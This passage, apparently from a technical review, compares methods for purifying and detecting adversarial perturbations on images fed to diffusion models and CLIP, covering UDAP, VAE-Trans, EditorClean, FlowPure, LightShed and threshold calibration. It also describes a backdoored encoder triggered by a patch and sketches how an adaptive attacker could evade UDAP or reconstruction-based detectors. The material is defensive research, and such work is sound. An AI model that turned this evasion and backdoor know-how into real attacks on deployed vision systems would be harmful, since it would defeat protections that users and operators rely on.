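The two free filters restored the person's likeness about as well as the diffusion models did against SimAC and DisDiff, but only partly against Anti-DreamBooth. DiffPure took about four seconds per photograph at its default setting of 50 steps, which is negligible for a handful of portraits.

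Generated images can show a recognisable face and still be of poor quality. Chen's group measured quality with BRISQUE, which needs no reference image and gives better pictures lower scores. For the prompt "a photo of sks person", training on unprotected photographs gave a score of 7.0, and protecting them with Anti-DreamBooth raised it to 36.9. DiffPure brought the score back down to 10.6, while the filters left it at 36.1. GrIDPure gave the highest identity similarity but worsened the score to 46.2, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it cleaned too much. They did not train on cleaned unprotected photographs, which would have shown how much the cleaning itself reduces quality.

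Chen's group attribute DiffPure's success partly to the added noise, which they say turns the input into almost pure noise and so erases the perturbation. Their own setting of 50 steps adds too little noise for this. On the usual 1,000-step schedule, it gives an ᾱ of about 0.97 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.17. The perturbation therefore remains, along with most of the picture, and here too the reverse steps have to remove it.

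The paper concludes that none of the existing protections withstands purification. The detailed results cover only one person, with 30 generated pictures per prompt, though tests of SimAC on a second person showed the same pattern. A more serious limitation is that the paper leaves out PID and MetaCloak, which both partly survived diffusion-based denoising in the tests by Zheng's group.

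## Purifying the latent representation

If a perturbation survives input denoising, the encoder can still turn an almost clean picture into a badly wrong latent. Several purification methods keep the picture as a reference and search for a latent that fits it better than the one the encoder produced.

Purifying the latent makes sense because experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the damage arises in the encoder. A search over latents also has 48 times fewer values to adjust than a search over pixels, since Stable Diffusion represents a 512×512 colour image, which has 786,432 values, by a latent of 16,384 values.

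### How sensitive the encoder is

Stable Diffusion draws its latent from the encoder's mean μ and variance σ²:

z = μ + σ·n,

where n is fresh Gaussian noise. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, compared how strongly the two branches of the encoder react to small changes in the picture. They used the Lipschitz constant K, the smallest number for which

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K·‖δ‖

holds for every image x and change δ. Here f is one branch of the encoder, and the bars stand for total length. For Stable Diffusion 1, K was 0.67 for the mean branch and 5.59 for the variance branch. The averages over five encoders were 0.78 and 6.46, so the variance branch was about eight times as sensitive.

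Qiu and colleagues conclude that the mean branch weakens perturbations, and that protections which rely on shifting the mean therefore fail. The comparison between the branches fits the earlier finding in *PID*, but 0.67 can hardly be a true upper limit. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a perturbation that changes every value of a 512×512 image by 8/255 has a total length of about 56. If 0.67 were the limit, the mean could move by at most 37, or about 0.29 per latent value. Stable Diffusion multiplies its latents by 0.18 to give them a typical spread of 1, which reduces the shift to only 0.05. PhotoGuard, which moves a photograph's latent towards that of a grey picture, could barely work within such a limit, even at twice the perturbation budget. The constants are therefore safer to read as typical sensitivities than as worst cases.

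VOID is a protective perturbation that raises σ as far as possible, so that random noise dominates the latent. It also weakens the prompt's influence on the denoising network. At a budget of 8/255, it raised the average FID of edits and personalised pictures to 365, while the strongest of 24 earlier protections reached 113. After encoding, images protected by VOID had a cosine similarity close to zero with the originals, compared with about 0.65 for earlier protections.

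A purifier given only such a latent can recover almost nothing, so it needs the input image. An operator can also leave out the random term and use only the mean, μ, although the perturbation may have shifted that as well.

### Sampling a latent that explains the picture

Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, a kind of model that researchers attacked and defended well before image generators became widespread. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, proposed correcting its latents by sampling. Their starting point is that the encoder only approximates, in a single pass, which latents could have produced a picture. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer:

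p(z | x′) ∝ p(x′ | z)·p(z).

The term p(z) measures how common a latent is, and p(x′ | z) measures how well the image decoded from it matches the input. A small perturbation barely changes that match for any given latent, even if it greatly changes which latent the encoder produces. Kuzina and colleagues therefore expect the wrong latent to have a low probability under this formula, which they use to find a better one.

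Their method belongs to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes random steps designed to visit latents in proportion to their probability. They define an energy

U(z) = −ln p(x′ | z) − ln p(z),

which is low for probable latents, and start from the encoder's output. Each step gives the latent a random push v and follows the resulting path along the slopes of U, as if a ball were rolling over a landscape. The total energy is H = U + ½‖v‖². The method accepts the end of the path with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)) and otherwise stays where it was.

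Kuzina and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the corrected latents for a perturbed picture can be from the encoder's latents for the clean one. The limit is the sum of three errors: how far the MCMC chain is from convergence, how much the exact posterior differs between the two pictures, and how inaccurate the encoder is on the clean picture. Running more steps reduces only the convergence error. The difference between the posteriors vanishes as the perturbation shrinks to zero, but the theorem gives no figure for a budget such as 8/255.

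In tests on handwritten digits, clothing and celebrity portraits, the correction made autoencoders more robust than the alternative defences did. These autoencoders are generative models, though small by current standards, and the group also tested classifiers that read the latents. The attacker knew the encoder but had no access to the correction. Every correction step needs gradients through the decoder, which takes a lot of computation for large images.

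### How UDAP corrects a latent

UDAP (Universal Diffusion Adversarial Purification), by Zheng and colleagues, also checks the latent against the picture, but adds the noise-removing network to the check. It relies on DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit model, a way of running a diffusion model without fresh noise. At step t, the network predicts the noise ε̂ in the latent zₜ, which gives an estimate of the clean latent:

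ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1−ᾱₜ)·ε̂) / √ᾱₜ.

DDIM then mixes this estimate with the same predicted noise at the next lower noise level:

zₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁·ẑ₀ + √(1−ᾱₜ₋₁)·ε̂.

DDIM inversion turns a clean latent into a noisy one by applying the same rule with t+1 in place of t−1. DDIM reconstruction then denoises that latent with the original rule. The round trip would be exact if the network predicted the same noise at both ends of each step, but the predictions differ slightly and the differences accumulate.

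UDAP uses the round trip as follows:

1. It encodes the input x′ into a latent z.
2. It inverts z through 10 steps of a 20-step schedule, with an empty prompt.
3. It runs the 10 steps back and decodes the result into a picture x̂.
4. It measures the reconstruction error, L = ‖x̂ − x′‖².
5. If L is above 0.004, it adjusts z along the gradient that lowers L and returns to step 2, for at most 100 rounds.
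6. It decodes the corrected z into the purified image.

Only z changes, while the weights of the encoder, the noise-removing network and the decoder stay fixed. A full run of 100 rounds takes 2,000 forward passes through the noise-removing network, plus the gradient computations.

Zheng and colleagues found an average error of 0.004 for clean images, 0.034 for Anti-DreamBooth, 0.056 for Mist and 0.669 for PID. The largest error by far came from PID, which also disturbs the encoder most. Encoding and decoding alone may account for much of this error, since a latent full of random noise decodes badly even without a diffusion model. Comparing the errors with and without the DDIM steps would show how much those steps contribute.

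Matching a perturbed picture can remove the perturbation because the perturbed picture is still very close to the clean one in its pixels, and the decoder has learned to produce natural images. A latent that decodes to the right scene will therefore not necessarily reproduce the perturbation's fine pattern. Stopping early may also help. If L is the average squared error over values scaled from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 on a 0 to 1 scale becomes 16/255. When every value is shifted by that amount, even a perfect copy of the clean picture would have an error of (16/255)², or about 0.004. Pushing the error much lower would mean copying some of the perturbation.

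### UDAP compared with input denoising

Zheng and colleagues compared UDAP with DiffPure and GrIDPure in DreamBooth tests on celebrity portraits, so the results are for a generative model. Each table entry gives the face detection failure rate, followed by identity similarity. Training on clean portraits gave 0.09 and 0.63. Anti-Diffusion is an earlier protection, by Zheng and other researchers, that adjusts the text prompt while searching for the perturbation.

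| Perturbation | No cleaning | DiffPure | GrIDPure | UDAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.87 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.42 | 0.21 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.57 |
| Mist | 0.12 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.56 | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.11 / 0.61 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.14 / 0.58 | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.09 / 0.62 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 0.59 / 0.25 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.46 | 0.22 / 0.51 |
| MetaCloak | 0.73 / 0.03 | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.24 / 0.53 |

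UDAP's advantage over GrIDPure is largest on MetaCloak, where its failure rate is half as high. On Mist the failure rates hardly differ, since there was little damage to undo. UDAP brings both measures back to about the level of clean training against Anti-DreamBooth, but not against MetaCloak, where the FID also remains at 265, compared with 142 for clean portraits.

The comparison somewhat favours UDAP. The two denoisers ran at their default settings, although the right amount of noise varies widely between tasks. UDAP also uses a version of Stable Diffusion, the same family as the model that learns from the purified images. It does not have to be the same version the protector used. The failure rate was 0.09 or 0.10 when perturbations were computed on version 1.4 and purification used version 2.1, or the reverse.

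Zheng and colleagues report about 3 seconds per image on eight A6000 graphics processors working together, or about 24 seconds of processor time per image if all eight were busy throughout. That is easily manageable for someone preparing a few portraits for training, but it may be too much for an online editor with many users.

### Where to set the threshold

The threshold of 0.004 is the average error over 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs. An average is a poor cut-off for deciding which images need correction, because many clean images have errors above it. If clean errors were spread evenly around their average, half of all clean images would go through at least one unnecessary round of correction.

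Purification did little harm when Zheng and colleagues applied it to a training set of only clean portraits. Identity similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.62 and the FID rose from 142.4 to 144.5. At least for faces, the main drawback is the time purification takes. Pictures with small text or dense texture may reconstruct less accurately and degrade more, so an operator should measure the reconstruction error on clean images of the kind the system will receive.

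A small change in the threshold had a much larger effect on perturbed images. Zheng and colleagues built training sets in which Anti-DreamBooth had perturbed two of each person's four portraits and tried several stopping rules.

| Stopping rule | Identity similarity | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error below 0.002 | 0.66 | 146.7 | 18 |
| Error below 0.003 | 0.66 | 144.8 | 7 |
| Error below 0.004 | 0.63 | 145.7 | 3 |
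| Error below 0.005 | 0.28 | 232.9 | 2 |
| Always 100 rounds | 0.68 | 144.3 | 15 |
| Always 50 rounds | 0.22 | 164.5 | 8 |

Raising the threshold from 0.004 to 0.005 more than halves the likeness. Lowering it to 0.003 takes four more seconds but leaves a safety margin, so it is the better choice for a trainer with few images.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. At about 0.15 seconds per round, the 0.004 rule stops after roughly 20 rounds on average, or 40 for the perturbed portraits if the clean ones need none. Yet giving every portrait 50 rounds yields a much lower likeness, perhaps because a few difficult images need far more than 50. It is harder to explain why that likeness, 0.22, is below the 0.40 that the model reached with four perturbed portraits and no cleaning. Zheng and colleagues give no result for the mixed sets without purification, so it is unclear whether incomplete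 purification is worse than none.

### Does the proof hold?

Zheng and colleagues also offer a proof that perturbed images must reconstruct badly. They assume that the network's noise predictions for the clean and perturbed images differ by at least Q, a clearly visible amount, so the two images are still at least about Q apart after inversion to pure noise. They then treat inversion and reconstruction as exact opposites, and argue that the noise from the perturbed image must reconstruct to some other, ordinary image. Finally, they take a limit M on how much inversion can stretch distances and assume that M is far below 1. The reconstruction must then lie at least Q/M from the input, which is much more than Q.

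The assumption that reconstruction exactly reverses inversion rules out this conclusion, because it makes the reconstruction error zero for perturbed and clean images alike. The real errors arise because the reversal is inexact, which the proof does not model.

The limit M leads to another contradiction. It must also hold for the clean and the perturbed image, so

Q ≤ M·‖δ‖.

With M far below 1, the perturbation δ would have to be much larger than Q, which is already clearly visible, but the proof assumes that δ is small. The assumption about noise predictions is also doubtful, because Yang and colleagues found the noise-removing network hard to disturb. The argument also concerns inversion all the way to pure noise, whereas UDAP stops halfway.

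The high reconstruction errors have therefore been observed only for a few known perturbations. The errors may be a useful score for a detector, but a new perturbation will not necessarily produce them.

### What an attacker could do against latent purification

Zheng and colleagues did not test UDAP against an adaptive attack. They describe MetaCloak and Anti-Diffusion as designed to defeat purification, but MetaCloak's search simulates ordinary image processing and does not include UDAP. An attacker who knew how UDAP works could add the reconstruction error to the search and keep it below 0.004. UDAP would then stop with the latent almost unchanged. The attacker could compute the gradients for this, since UDAP itself uses gradients through the same networks.

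Latent diffusion purifiers can fail completely when an attack targets their inner workings. Qiu and colleagues tested two of them, OSCP and DBLP, in front of a classifier on ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the classifier kept 74% to 76% accuracy under standard attacks. Accuracy fell to about 0.1% under VOID's perturbations, which are designed to turn the purifier's output into noise and require no information about the classifier. This result is for classification, and the paper does not report the classifier's accuracy on VOID's perturbations without a purifier, so it is unclear whether the purifier created the weakness.

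UDAP might resist VOID better because it keeps comparing its result with the input picture. UDAP handled PID well, which targets the variance branch as VOID does, but the two perturbations may differ greatly in strength. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, PID reached an average FID of 31, compared with 365 for VOID. Like UDAP, the earlier method IMPRESS searches for an image that the autoencoder can reproduce consistently. After IMPRESS, edits of VOID-protected images still had an FID of 181, compared with 299 without cleaning.

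### Replacing the encoder

FLUX's success in removing Mist may be largely due to its different encoder. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents two purifiers based on this kind of mismatch.

VAE-Trans keeps Stable Diffusion's decoder D and retrains a copy of its encoder E. The new encoder Ẽ receives a picture with added Gaussian noise and learns to output the latent that the old encoder gives for the clean picture. Its loss is

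(1/d)·‖Ẽ(x + noise) − E(x)‖²,

where d is the number of latent values. Training used about 2,000 pictures and took an hour on one consumer graphics card. The purified image is D(Ẽ(x′)). An operator can also put the new encoder directly into the editing model, which then needs no extra steps for each image.

EditorClean uses a model that differs much more from the attacked one. It builds on FLUX.1-fill-dev, whose denoising network is a transformer, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a convolutional network. Zhao and colleagues adapted the model by adding about 0.1% more parameters and training it on side-by-side pairs of images, noisy on the left and clean on the right, with an instruction to repeat the scene without the noise. To clean a new image, EditorClean adds some Gaussian noise to it, then fills in the right-hand picture. This takes about a minute per image on the same kind of card,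 compared with 3 minutes for GrIDPure and 12 for IMPRESS.

The tests covered 2,100 edits in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 repainted part of an image. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels between edits of cleaned images and the same edits of the originals, so higher values are better. AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard target this kind of editing, and SDS reduces the computation needed to produce perturbations against the noise-removing network.

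| Protection | 16/255: none | JPEG | VAE-Trans | EditorClean | 8/255: JPEG | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 17.7 | 19.7 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 17.7 | 19.4 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
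| SDS | 16.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 17.7 | 19.4 |

For unprotected images, the same cleaning gave 22.2 with JPEG, 17.6 with VAE-Trans and 19.6 with EditorClean. At 8/255, VAE-Trans therefore scores about the same with or without a perturbation. It removes nearly all of the perturbation's effect, and most of the remaining difference comes from VAE-Trans itself. The same is true of EditorClean. JPEG leaves more of the perturbation but removes much less detail, so it beats VAE-Trans on all six protections at this budget. At 16/255, VAE-Trans clearly beats JPEG on three of the six, and JPEG wins only on DiffusionGuard.

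An operator who expects small perturbations therefore gains little fidelity from the new encoder. If most incoming images are clean, running VAE-Trans on all of them would do more harm than good. Results for overall image quality are more mixed. At 8/255, VAE-Trans had a better FID than JPEG against AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard, and a worse one against the other three.

EditorClean's best noise setting depends on the perturbation. Raising the standard deviation of the added noise from 0.05 to 0.15 improved edits from 16.8 to 18.3 dB for PhotoGuard at 16/255, but lowered them from 19.6 to 18.9 dB for DiffusionGuard. At the default of 0.10, EditorClean also restored personalised generation. It raised precision after DreamBooth training on Mist-protected images from 0.35 to 0.61, compared with 0.59 for unprotected images.

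Zhao and colleagues attribute EditorClean's lead mainly to the mismatch between its architecture and the attacked model's. They also computed perturbations on Step1X-Edit, an editor with a transformer like EditorClean's, and EditorClean still gave the edits closest to the originals. But EditorClean is also far larger than VAE-Trans and was trained differently, so these tests cannot isolate the effect of the mismatch. Computing perturbations on FLUX.1-fill-dev itself would be more informative and also show what an attacker who knows the purifier can achieve.

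In VOID's tests, changing the model weakened the perturbation but did not make it harmless. Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 disrupted that model's edits with an FID of 299, but reached only 105 on FLUX.1 Kontext and 87 on FLUX.2 Klein, two transformer-based editors. Random noise gave 8 and 11 on these two editors, and the edits of perturbed pictures still had severe colour shifts. Qiu and colleagues also tried retraining Stable Diffusion's encoder and noise-removing network together on protected pictures. This took two hours and 79 GB of memory, but the edits remained badly blurred.

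### Correcting CLIP's embedding

Vision-language models have no latent that a decoder can turn back into the picture, so the methods for image generators don't carry over directly. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) instead correct CLIP's image embedding, the single vector that CLIP compares with text. They tested the method only on classification, where CLIP picks the label whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding.

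CLIPure has two versions. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings to make an image's embedding more probable. CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. It moves the image's embedding towards that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a.", on the assumption that natural photographs lie closer to it than perturbed ones. Both versions scale the image's embedding to length 1, because CLIP compares only the directions of embeddings.

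Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, CLIPure-Cos reached 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier defence. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it reached 91.1%, compared with 71.7%. It is two to three orders of magnitude faster than purifiers that use generative models.

The geometry of CLIPure-Cos makes these results surprising. For an image embedding z and a text embedding t, both of length 1, the gradient of their cosine similarity is

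t − (z·t)·z.

Every step along it stays in the plane of z and t, so the corrected embedding is always a mixture a·z + b·t. Its match with the text for a class c is then proportional to

a·(z·t_c) + b·(t·t_c).

The product t·t_c is the same for every image, so the correction can change the answer only by favouring some classes over others according to a fixed ranking. It adds no information about the image. With enough steps, all images would end up at the same point. It is hard to see how this could restore so many correct answers under an attack that fully accounts for it, so the figures need checking with other attacks.

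Zhang and colleagues justify working on embeddings with a lower limit on the risk of purification. The limit is smaller when clean and perturbed samples are easier to tell apart, and they measured a gap between the two that was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP embeddings than for pixels. However, a smaller limit only means that the risk could be lower, since the actual risk may be well above it.

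CLIPure also can't be used with a model like LLaVA without changes. It corrects a single vector for the whole image, but LLaVA takes as input a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. A phrase such as "a photo of a." also doesn't describe what a particular patch should contain, such as the letters on a sign.

### Suppressing the attack without recovering the content

A purifier can block the result an attacker wants without restoring the correct one. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple latent purifier, used as a baseline for the paper's own method. The attacker has tampered with the encoder so that it gives any image with a certain patch the representation of a class the attacker chose. This attack, called a backdoor, differs from a small perturbation because the encoder's weights are corrupt and the patch is visible.

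The baseline uses a decoder that predicts the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts and the encoder's representation. It keeps the encoder and decoder fixed and adjusts the representation to reduce the decoder's error, much as UDAP adjusts the latent. A classifier then labels each of 1,000 ImageNet images from its adjusted representation.

| Strength of correction (100 steps) | Attacker's class | Correct class, with patch | Correct class, clean images |
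|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Step size 0.7 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 66.9% |
| Step size 1 | 22.5% | 0.1% | 47.4% |
| Step size 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

At the largest step size shown, the model no longer predicts the attacker's class, but it also loses almost every correct answer on clean images. Across all settings, the purifier recovered the correct class for at most 0.20% of the images with the patch, compared with 0.10% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. On two backdoored CLIP encoders, the best result was 1.7%, up from 0.6% without correction.

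The failure applies only partly to UDAP. The baseline's decoder also receives parts of the picture, so it can lower its error without a correct representation, whereas UDAP's decoder receives only the latent. UDAP's portraits also regained their likeness after purification. Still, a low reconstruction error or a failed attack does not prove recovery for either method.

To recover the correct class, the Platonic Defense sends the same picture through two other encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and trains a network to predict from their outputs what the suspect encoder should have produced. In classification tests, this raised the share of correct classes from 0.6% to 66.5%, averaged over seven backdoors, and the average against ordinary small perturbations was 63.7%.

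The extra encoders help only if the attacker has not corrupted them too. In a version with four reference encoders, accuracy on attacked images was 62.5% when all four were clean. It fell to 32.4% when the attacker had also corrupted SigLIP2, to 4.1% when DINOv2 was corrupted as well, and to zero when all four were corrupted.

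## Detecting perturbed inputs and setting the threshold

Denoising and purification add delay and remove detail. A detector can spare most clean inputs these effects, because the operator flags only inputs that score above a threshold. In practice, the threshold and the rarity of attacks matter as much as how well the score separates perturbed inputs from clean ones.

### Reconstruction error and likelihood

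A generative model trained on clean images should find a perturbed image improbable. The most direct score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives the image. PixelDefend, an early defence for classifiers, relied on such probabilities. Diffusion models do not provide p(x) cheaply, but their training loss can stand in for it:

s(x) = average of ‖n − ε̂‖²,

where n is the true noise and ε̂ the predicted noise. AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth perturb images to raise exactly this loss, so the score should expose them. It may miss a PhotoGuard perturbation that moves the latent towards that of a plain grey picture, because a grey picture is easy to denoise.

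Reconstruction error is the other common choice. The simplest version uses only the autoencoder:

s(x) = d(x, D(E(x))),

where d is a distance between pictures. UDAP's version adds the noise-removing network. Its average errors for clean and perturbed images were far apart, but averages do not reveal how many individual images overlap. A clean picture full of fine texture could score higher than a smooth, perturbed portrait.

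Researchers also use reconstruction error to find AI-generated images, which autoencoders and diffusion models usually reproduce more accurately than photographs. If a service's users upload generated images, a perturbed one may stay below a threshold based on photographs because its error started out low.

Attacks on detectors of generated images also show how easily an attacker can steer the error. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors with a budget of 8/255 and full access to their internals. Each test set had 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. Accuracy fell to almost 0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the perturbations must have made photographs look generated and generated images look like photographs. For AEROBLADE, which compares the autoencoder's error with a threshold, this means the attack could both raise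 and lower the error.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows that imperceptible perturbations can increase the reconstruction error. Such an increase would help a defender detect perturbed inputs, but an attacker who knows about the detector could evade it by keeping the error low.

### How the output changes after light cleaning

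A perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so a light filter can weaken it while barely affecting the rest of the picture. A detector can therefore run the model on the input with and without the filter and compare the outputs:

s(x) = |f(T(x)) − f(x)|,

where T is the filter and f is the model's output. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tested this with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its 3×3 neighbourhood. Their models were classifiers that judge whether a face is fake, and the perturbations were meant to make fakes pass as real.

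Kim and his co-authors measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random perturbed image higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. EFFORT, the best of six classifiers built on the same CLIP encoder, had an AUROC of 0.98 on the team's own perturbed faces and 0.81 to 0.89 on three other groups of images. EFFORT was one of the targets of the team's own perturbations, so the lower figures are a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. The other five classifiers ranged from 0.41 to 0.91, and it is not clear from the experiments why EFFORT did so much better.

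A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks. If the clean and perturbed scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 90% of perturbed images at a 5% false alarm rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.89 would catch only about 54%.

JPEG compression weakens the signal further, since it removes much of the fine detail that the filter would have changed. At quality 80, EFFORT's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.79. At quality 70, it was 0.47 for face swaps, no better than guessing. Combining the responses to four filters raised the AUROC for the team's own faces at quality 80 from 0.79 to 0.88, but weighting the responses required perturbed examples. A service that receives mostly compressed photographs can't rely on this signal alone.

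An operator should compare the classifier's raw outputs before and after filtering, rather than values recovered from probabilities. In a pilot test with the simplest classifier, the filter shifted the raw output by an average of 31 for perturbed images and 0.85 for real ones. When Kim and colleagues converted the output to a probability and back, the shift for perturbed images shrank to 0.30, because the software cuts off probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

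A vision-language model has no single output of this kind, but the operator could compare the image embeddings before and after filtering. The embeddings of clean and perturbed images respond differently to added noise, and DiffCAP's calibration already uses this difference. It is unclear how well the comparison would work as a detector, since the deepfake results are all for classifiers.

### The size of the correction

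A purifier that leaves clean images almost unchanged can double as a detector, because a large correction suggests a perturbation. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, trained a network on pairs of perturbed images x₀ and their clean originals x₁. During training, the network receives a blend of the two,

xₜ = (1−t)·x₀ + t·x₁,

and learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. To purify an image, FlowPure starts at t = 0 and follows the network's predictions, called velocities, in ten small steps to t = 1. The detection score is the squared length of the first velocity:

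s(x) = ‖v(0, x)‖².

At t = 0, the network receives the input itself and predicts the entire correction, so the score estimates the squared length of the perturbation. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values. If a perturbation changes each of them by 8/255, its squared length is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, whereas the score for a clean image should be close to zero. The score requires only the first of the ten purification steps, so it adds almost no computation.

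Collaert and colleagues tested FlowPure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers against an attacker who did not know about the purifier. It detected PGD perturbations almost perfectly but was less reliable against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that still alters the label. BEYOND, a detector that compares an image with 50 cropped, flipped or recoloured copies, generally did better on that attack. A score based on the size of the correction will always be less reliable at detecting small perturbations, however much damage they do.

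FlowPure also needs examples of attacks. The version for PGD was trained on perturbations with budgets between 0 and 0.05 (about 13/255). Training on one attack can help detect another, since the version trained on Carlini–Wagner examples also detected PGD well. Another version is trained only on clean images and Gaussian noise, but its input at t = 0 is pure noise rather than an image, so its first velocity would not measure a perturbation.

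### Fingerprints of known tools

Glaze and NightShade are free to download, so anyone can run them on their own pictures and obtain as many matched pairs of clean and protected images as they need. LightShed learns the tools' fingerprints from such examples. Its autoencoder suppresses the content of a picture and outputs an estimate δ̂ of the perturbation alone. The detection score is the Shannon entropy of that estimate,

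H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of pixels in δ̂ with the value k. A blank estimate has an entropy of zero, and a varied pattern has a higher one. LightShed flags images with an entropy above about 0.07 and subtracts δ̂ to clean them.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) report that LightShed detected 99.98% of NightShade images with no false alarms. This result is unusually strong and concerns perturbations made to disrupt image generators.

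Detection is less reliable for patterns that LightShed did not learn. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, combined six kinds of noise with six masks at eight strengths and added each combination to a copy of the same picture. LightShed flagged 94% of the 48 images with NightShade's noise, 50% of those with Glaze's noise and all of those with noise from both tools. It flagged none of the images with Gaussian noise enlarged to four times its original scale.

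These percentages are consistent with the 99.98% figure because the masks weakened the noise, in some cases to about a tenth of its strength. Missing such faint noise may not matter if it no longer protects the picture, but Martin and his co-authors did not test whether it does. They also did not test whether the enlarged Gaussian noise would disrupt a generator. Still, the result shows that a fingerprint detector can miss a pattern outside its training data. In a later version of the study, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, the team adapted noise to the texture of each picture, and LightShed detected it at a rate between those for Glaze and NightShade.

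Ordinary Gaussian noise at its original scale triggered LightShed in 77% of cases, so grainy photographs could cause false alarms that did not occur in the original evaluation. An operator should include grainy photographs in the test set.

### Which signals need examples of the attack

| Signal | Score | Needs perturbed examples? | Evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood or reconstruction error | −log p(x), or distance between the input and its copy | No | Protected images for generators, detectors of generated images |
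| Response to light cleaning | Change in the model's output | No, except to combine several filters | Deepfake classifiers |
| Size of the correction | Squared length of FlowPure's first velocity | Yes | CIFAR classifiers |
| Known fingerprints | Entropy of LightShed's estimated perturbation | Yes | Protected images for generators |

Signals that need only clean data suit a service whose operator cannot predict the attack. Examples of the attack make a detector more sensitive to familiar perturbations, but the operator has to update it when new tools appear. Examples are also useful when developing a signal that doesn't require them. Kim's team had to test all six classifiers on perturbed images to find that EFFORT was the best.

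### Setting the threshold from clean data

To set a threshold, the operator first chooses an acceptable false alarm rate α, then collects n clean inputs that the detector did not see in training. After sorting their scores from lowest to highest, the operator uses the score at position

k = (n+1)·(1−α), rounded up,

as the threshold. With 1,000 clean images and a target of 5%, k is 951. A new clean image of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it will exceed the threshold with a probability of 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

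Setting a threshold for a lower false alarm rate requires many more clean images. With 1,000 images, the true rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the 5% target. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on the one or two highest scores, so a single unusual photograph could change it substantially. Even if a test on 1,000 clean images produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

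The clean images must also resemble those that the system will receive. Kim and colleagues learned this from two detectors that failed after promising pilots. One measured how far an image's internal features were from those of typical images, relative to their normal spread. It separated perturbed images perfectly in a pilot with 100 images per category, but detected nothing in the full set of 24,404 images, not even the 1,002 faces that the team had perturbed itself. The team had recalculated the reference statistics on the larger set, which made the average distance almost seven times as large, but had kept the decision boundary from the pilot.

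The other detector measured how cropping changed the outputs of eight classifiers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 in the pilot, but often flagged heavily compressed images as perturbed. Its false alarm rate was 87% for images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50 and 7% for those at 90 or above. An operator can reduce these false alarms by setting a separate threshold for each range of compression quality, but the detector will then catch fewer attacks on heavily compressed images.

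Setting a threshold on a mixture of clean and attacked examples is also risky, because the best threshold depends on their proportions. The same team made this mistake with a rule for recognising deepfakes, which seemed a clear gain when tested on 5,000 fake and 2,000 real images. The rule caught 825 more fakes, an extra 16.5% of them, but also wrongly flagged 392 more real images, an extra 19.6%. It could therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the images were fake.

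In the competition the team built the rule for, the system correctly recognised only 43% to 57% of real images. The team blames the threshold, but an extra 19.6% of false alarms would explain less than half of these errors, so the underlying classifiers probably also performed worse on the new images. Setting the threshold from clean data alone avoids the problem with proportions, but not the problem of unfamiliar images.

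### Why most flagged inputs are clean

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacked inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacked, it flags 95 of them, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs, or about 1.9%, are attacked.

In general, if π is the share of attacked inputs, d the detection rate and α the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

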